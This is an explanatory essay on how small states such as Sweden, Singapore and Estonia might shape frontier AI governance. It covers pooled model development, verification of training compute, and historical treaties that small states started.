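Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, members of a working group at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, proposed in August 2026 that mid-sized economies build frontier models together. They argue that a country like Sweden must either adopt foreign AI and depend on the state that controls the supply, or avoid it and risk falling irreversibly behind. They add that even guaranteed access would not make AI safe, because the people who train a model decide which behaviour to reward. In their view, countries that want a say in those decisions need their own developer.

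Members would pool computing power, energy, skilled people and data. Sweden could offer low-carbon electricity and researchers, and other members could bring more chips. A small group of countries would start and admit others later.

The proposal depends on distributed training. Normally, all the chips that train a frontier model sit close together because they constantly exchange data. In one common version of distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine their changes. This requires much less communication, so data centres in several countries can share the work.

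The cost for a small member could be modest. Estonia produces about 0.2% of the EU's output, so if the members divided the cost of a five-billion-dollar cluster in proportion to output, Estonia would pay about $10 million, before electricity and staff. But if votes were divided the same way, it would have only about 0.2% of them. A small member would need an equal vote, or a veto over withdrawing the model, to be much safer than it is as an American company's customer.

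Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that the biggest obstacle is that Europe has about a tenth as much working AI computing power as the United States. Pooling it does not create more, and the newest techniques for distributed training are unproven at the scale of the largest models. Buying more chips would mean asking the US government again, this time to equip a competitor.

The partnership would not necessarily be safer either, as they acknowledge. Governments that had spent billions to catch up would face pressure to release a model quickly. Democratic control might lead them to choose differently from a private company, but only if the members agreed on safety rules before they started to compete.

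### Singapore as a place to test verification

Richardson and Plueckebaum (2026), in *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, think Singapore could help slow AI development. They welcome support from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for placing outside auditors inside their companies, but doubt that companies can police themselves when safety conflicts with profit. They think countries could coordinate the pace of development if each could check that the others were keeping their promises, and that Singapore's institutions make it a good place to bring the parties together and test these checks.

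A 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit gives an idea of what such a check might involve:

1. Inspectors keep track of where advanced chips are.
2. The chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model they are training, in a form that the owner cannot secretly change.
3. The developer gives inspectors a record of the whole training run.
4. Inspectors compare the snapshots with the record and repeat small parts of the run to see whether they get the same result.

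If everything matches, the developer has shown how much computing it used without publishing its model. This check is difficult to do without leaking trade secrets or missing a hidden cluster.

Singapore has data centres, an AI safety institute, and both American and Chinese companies. The Singapore Consensus also showed that the country can get American and Chinese researchers to agree on a list of problems. Engineers could rehearse the checks there, using a small cluster and a harmless model, before either government promised anything.

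The monitoring of nuclear tests is a good precedent. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, scientists from several countries began working out how to detect underground tests from the shaking of the ground. They tested their methods in international trials while governments were still far from an agreement, so much of the technical work was done by the time a complete test ban was negotiated in the 1990s. The treaty has not entered into force, but its monitoring network is running and has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has announced.

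Verification can remove the fear that the other side will cheat, which is one reason governments refuse limits, but it can't make a government want one. Singapore would also have to convince both powers that its inspectors were independent. Washington already suspects that Chinese companies use the region to get American computing power, and Beijing's handling of Manus shows how far it will go to keep AI skills in China. Verification work is still one of the better uses of a small state's expertise, because it costs little and would be ready if the two powers changed their minds.

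### Three small states that changed international law

Small states have sometimes started rules that great powers later had to deal with.

| State | Proposal | First raised | Treaty in force | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Stop the spread of nuclear weapons | 1958 | 1970 | 12 |
| Malta | Treat the deep seabed as the common heritage of mankind | 1967 | 1994 | 27 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Create an international criminal court | 1989 | 2002 | 13 |

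Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the UN General Assembly in 1958. He withdrew his first draft resolution after many states abstained, then returned with new versions until the Assembly adopted one unanimously in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union came to share his aim because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and in 1967 they proposed identical draft treaties. The treaty let them keep their own weapons, so the rule Ireland had promoted restrained other countries more than it restrained the two powers.

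Three years after Malta became independent, its ambassador, Arvid Pardo, asked the UN General Assembly to reserve the seabed beyond national waters for everyone's benefit. People expected the seabed's minerals to be valuable, but nobody was mining them yet, so there was no powerful industry to displace. Negotiations still took until 1982, and industrial countries then got the mining rules changed before the treaty took effect. The United States has never ratified the treaty, and in 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining in international waters.

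Arthur Robinson, the prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, revived an old plan for an international criminal court because drug traffickers were too powerful for his country's courts. The end of the Cold War and the mass killings in Yugoslavia and Rwanda then gave the idea much wider support. Governments adopted the court's statute in 1998 over the opposition of the United States and China, but the statute did not cover drug trafficking.

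The International Criminal Court has operated without the United States or China as members, but it still relied on American technology. After the US government sanctioned the court's chief prosecutor in 2025, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court.

Ireland's success depended on an interest that both rivals shared. The United States and China may share one on AI, since neither wants terrorists to use it to make a biological weapon. Chatham House reports that the two governments agreed in May 2026 to reopen official talks on AI safety. A small state could draft a narrow rule to prevent biological misuse, such as compulsory screening of DNA orders, and offer it to both. It would be much harder to persuade them to accept a rule that restrained their own frontier developers, because each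 fears falling behind the other.

Small states no longer have the advantage Malta had, because the companies that would have to accept new AI rules are already among the most valuable in the world, and their governments see them as strategic assets.

Small states can follow Trinidad and Tobago's route only in part. Willing states can agree on how people and companies use AI inside their borders, which is the aim of the Council of Europe's convention, but such an agreement does not bind laboratories elsewhere. It could still include shared evidence rules and common purchasing terms, which do not need US consent.

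Time is the biggest difference, because even the fastest of the three treaties took twelve years, while open-weight models now catch up with closed ones in hacking ability within months. A treaty that names particular models or abilities would be out of date before it took effect, but one that creates lasting duties, such as reporting serious incidents, would stay useful for longer.

### Singapore's call for a compact

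Singapore has asked companies to help make the rules. On 15 October 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for "a new compact between governments, technology companies and the wider international community" (Chee, 2026, *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*). He wanted a frank, shared assessment of the risks, followed by common norms and guardrails. He said small and developing countries had to be part of any agreement because a few powerful states and companies should not monopolise the rules.

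Balakrishnan compared today's technology companies to the British and Dutch East India Companies, which raised armies, signed treaties and ruled territory. He said he hoped today's companies were different, but their decisions on access, deployment and safeguards affect other countries' security, so he thinks diplomats have to deal with the companies directly. He cited Singapore's chairmanship of a UN working group on digital security from 2021 to 2025 as evidence that rivals can still agree on norms. The group's agreements were voluntary, so they are weaker evidence that states will follow the norms they accept.

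No supplier state or developer appears to have publicly accepted the compact as a whole. OpenAI has said it backs Singapore's call for transparency about AI incidents, which is a narrower request. Anthropic signed its memorandum with Singapore the day before the speech, so the memorandum was not a response to the speech.

Developers have some reason to promise customers notice before withdrawing a model and a report when something goes wrong, because a hospital or ministry is more likely to build on a model that comes with those promises. Small states could put both promises into a standard contract and agree to favour suppliers that sign it. A developer could also promise to tell its customers about an order from its own government as soon as the law allows, though it could not promise to defy the order.
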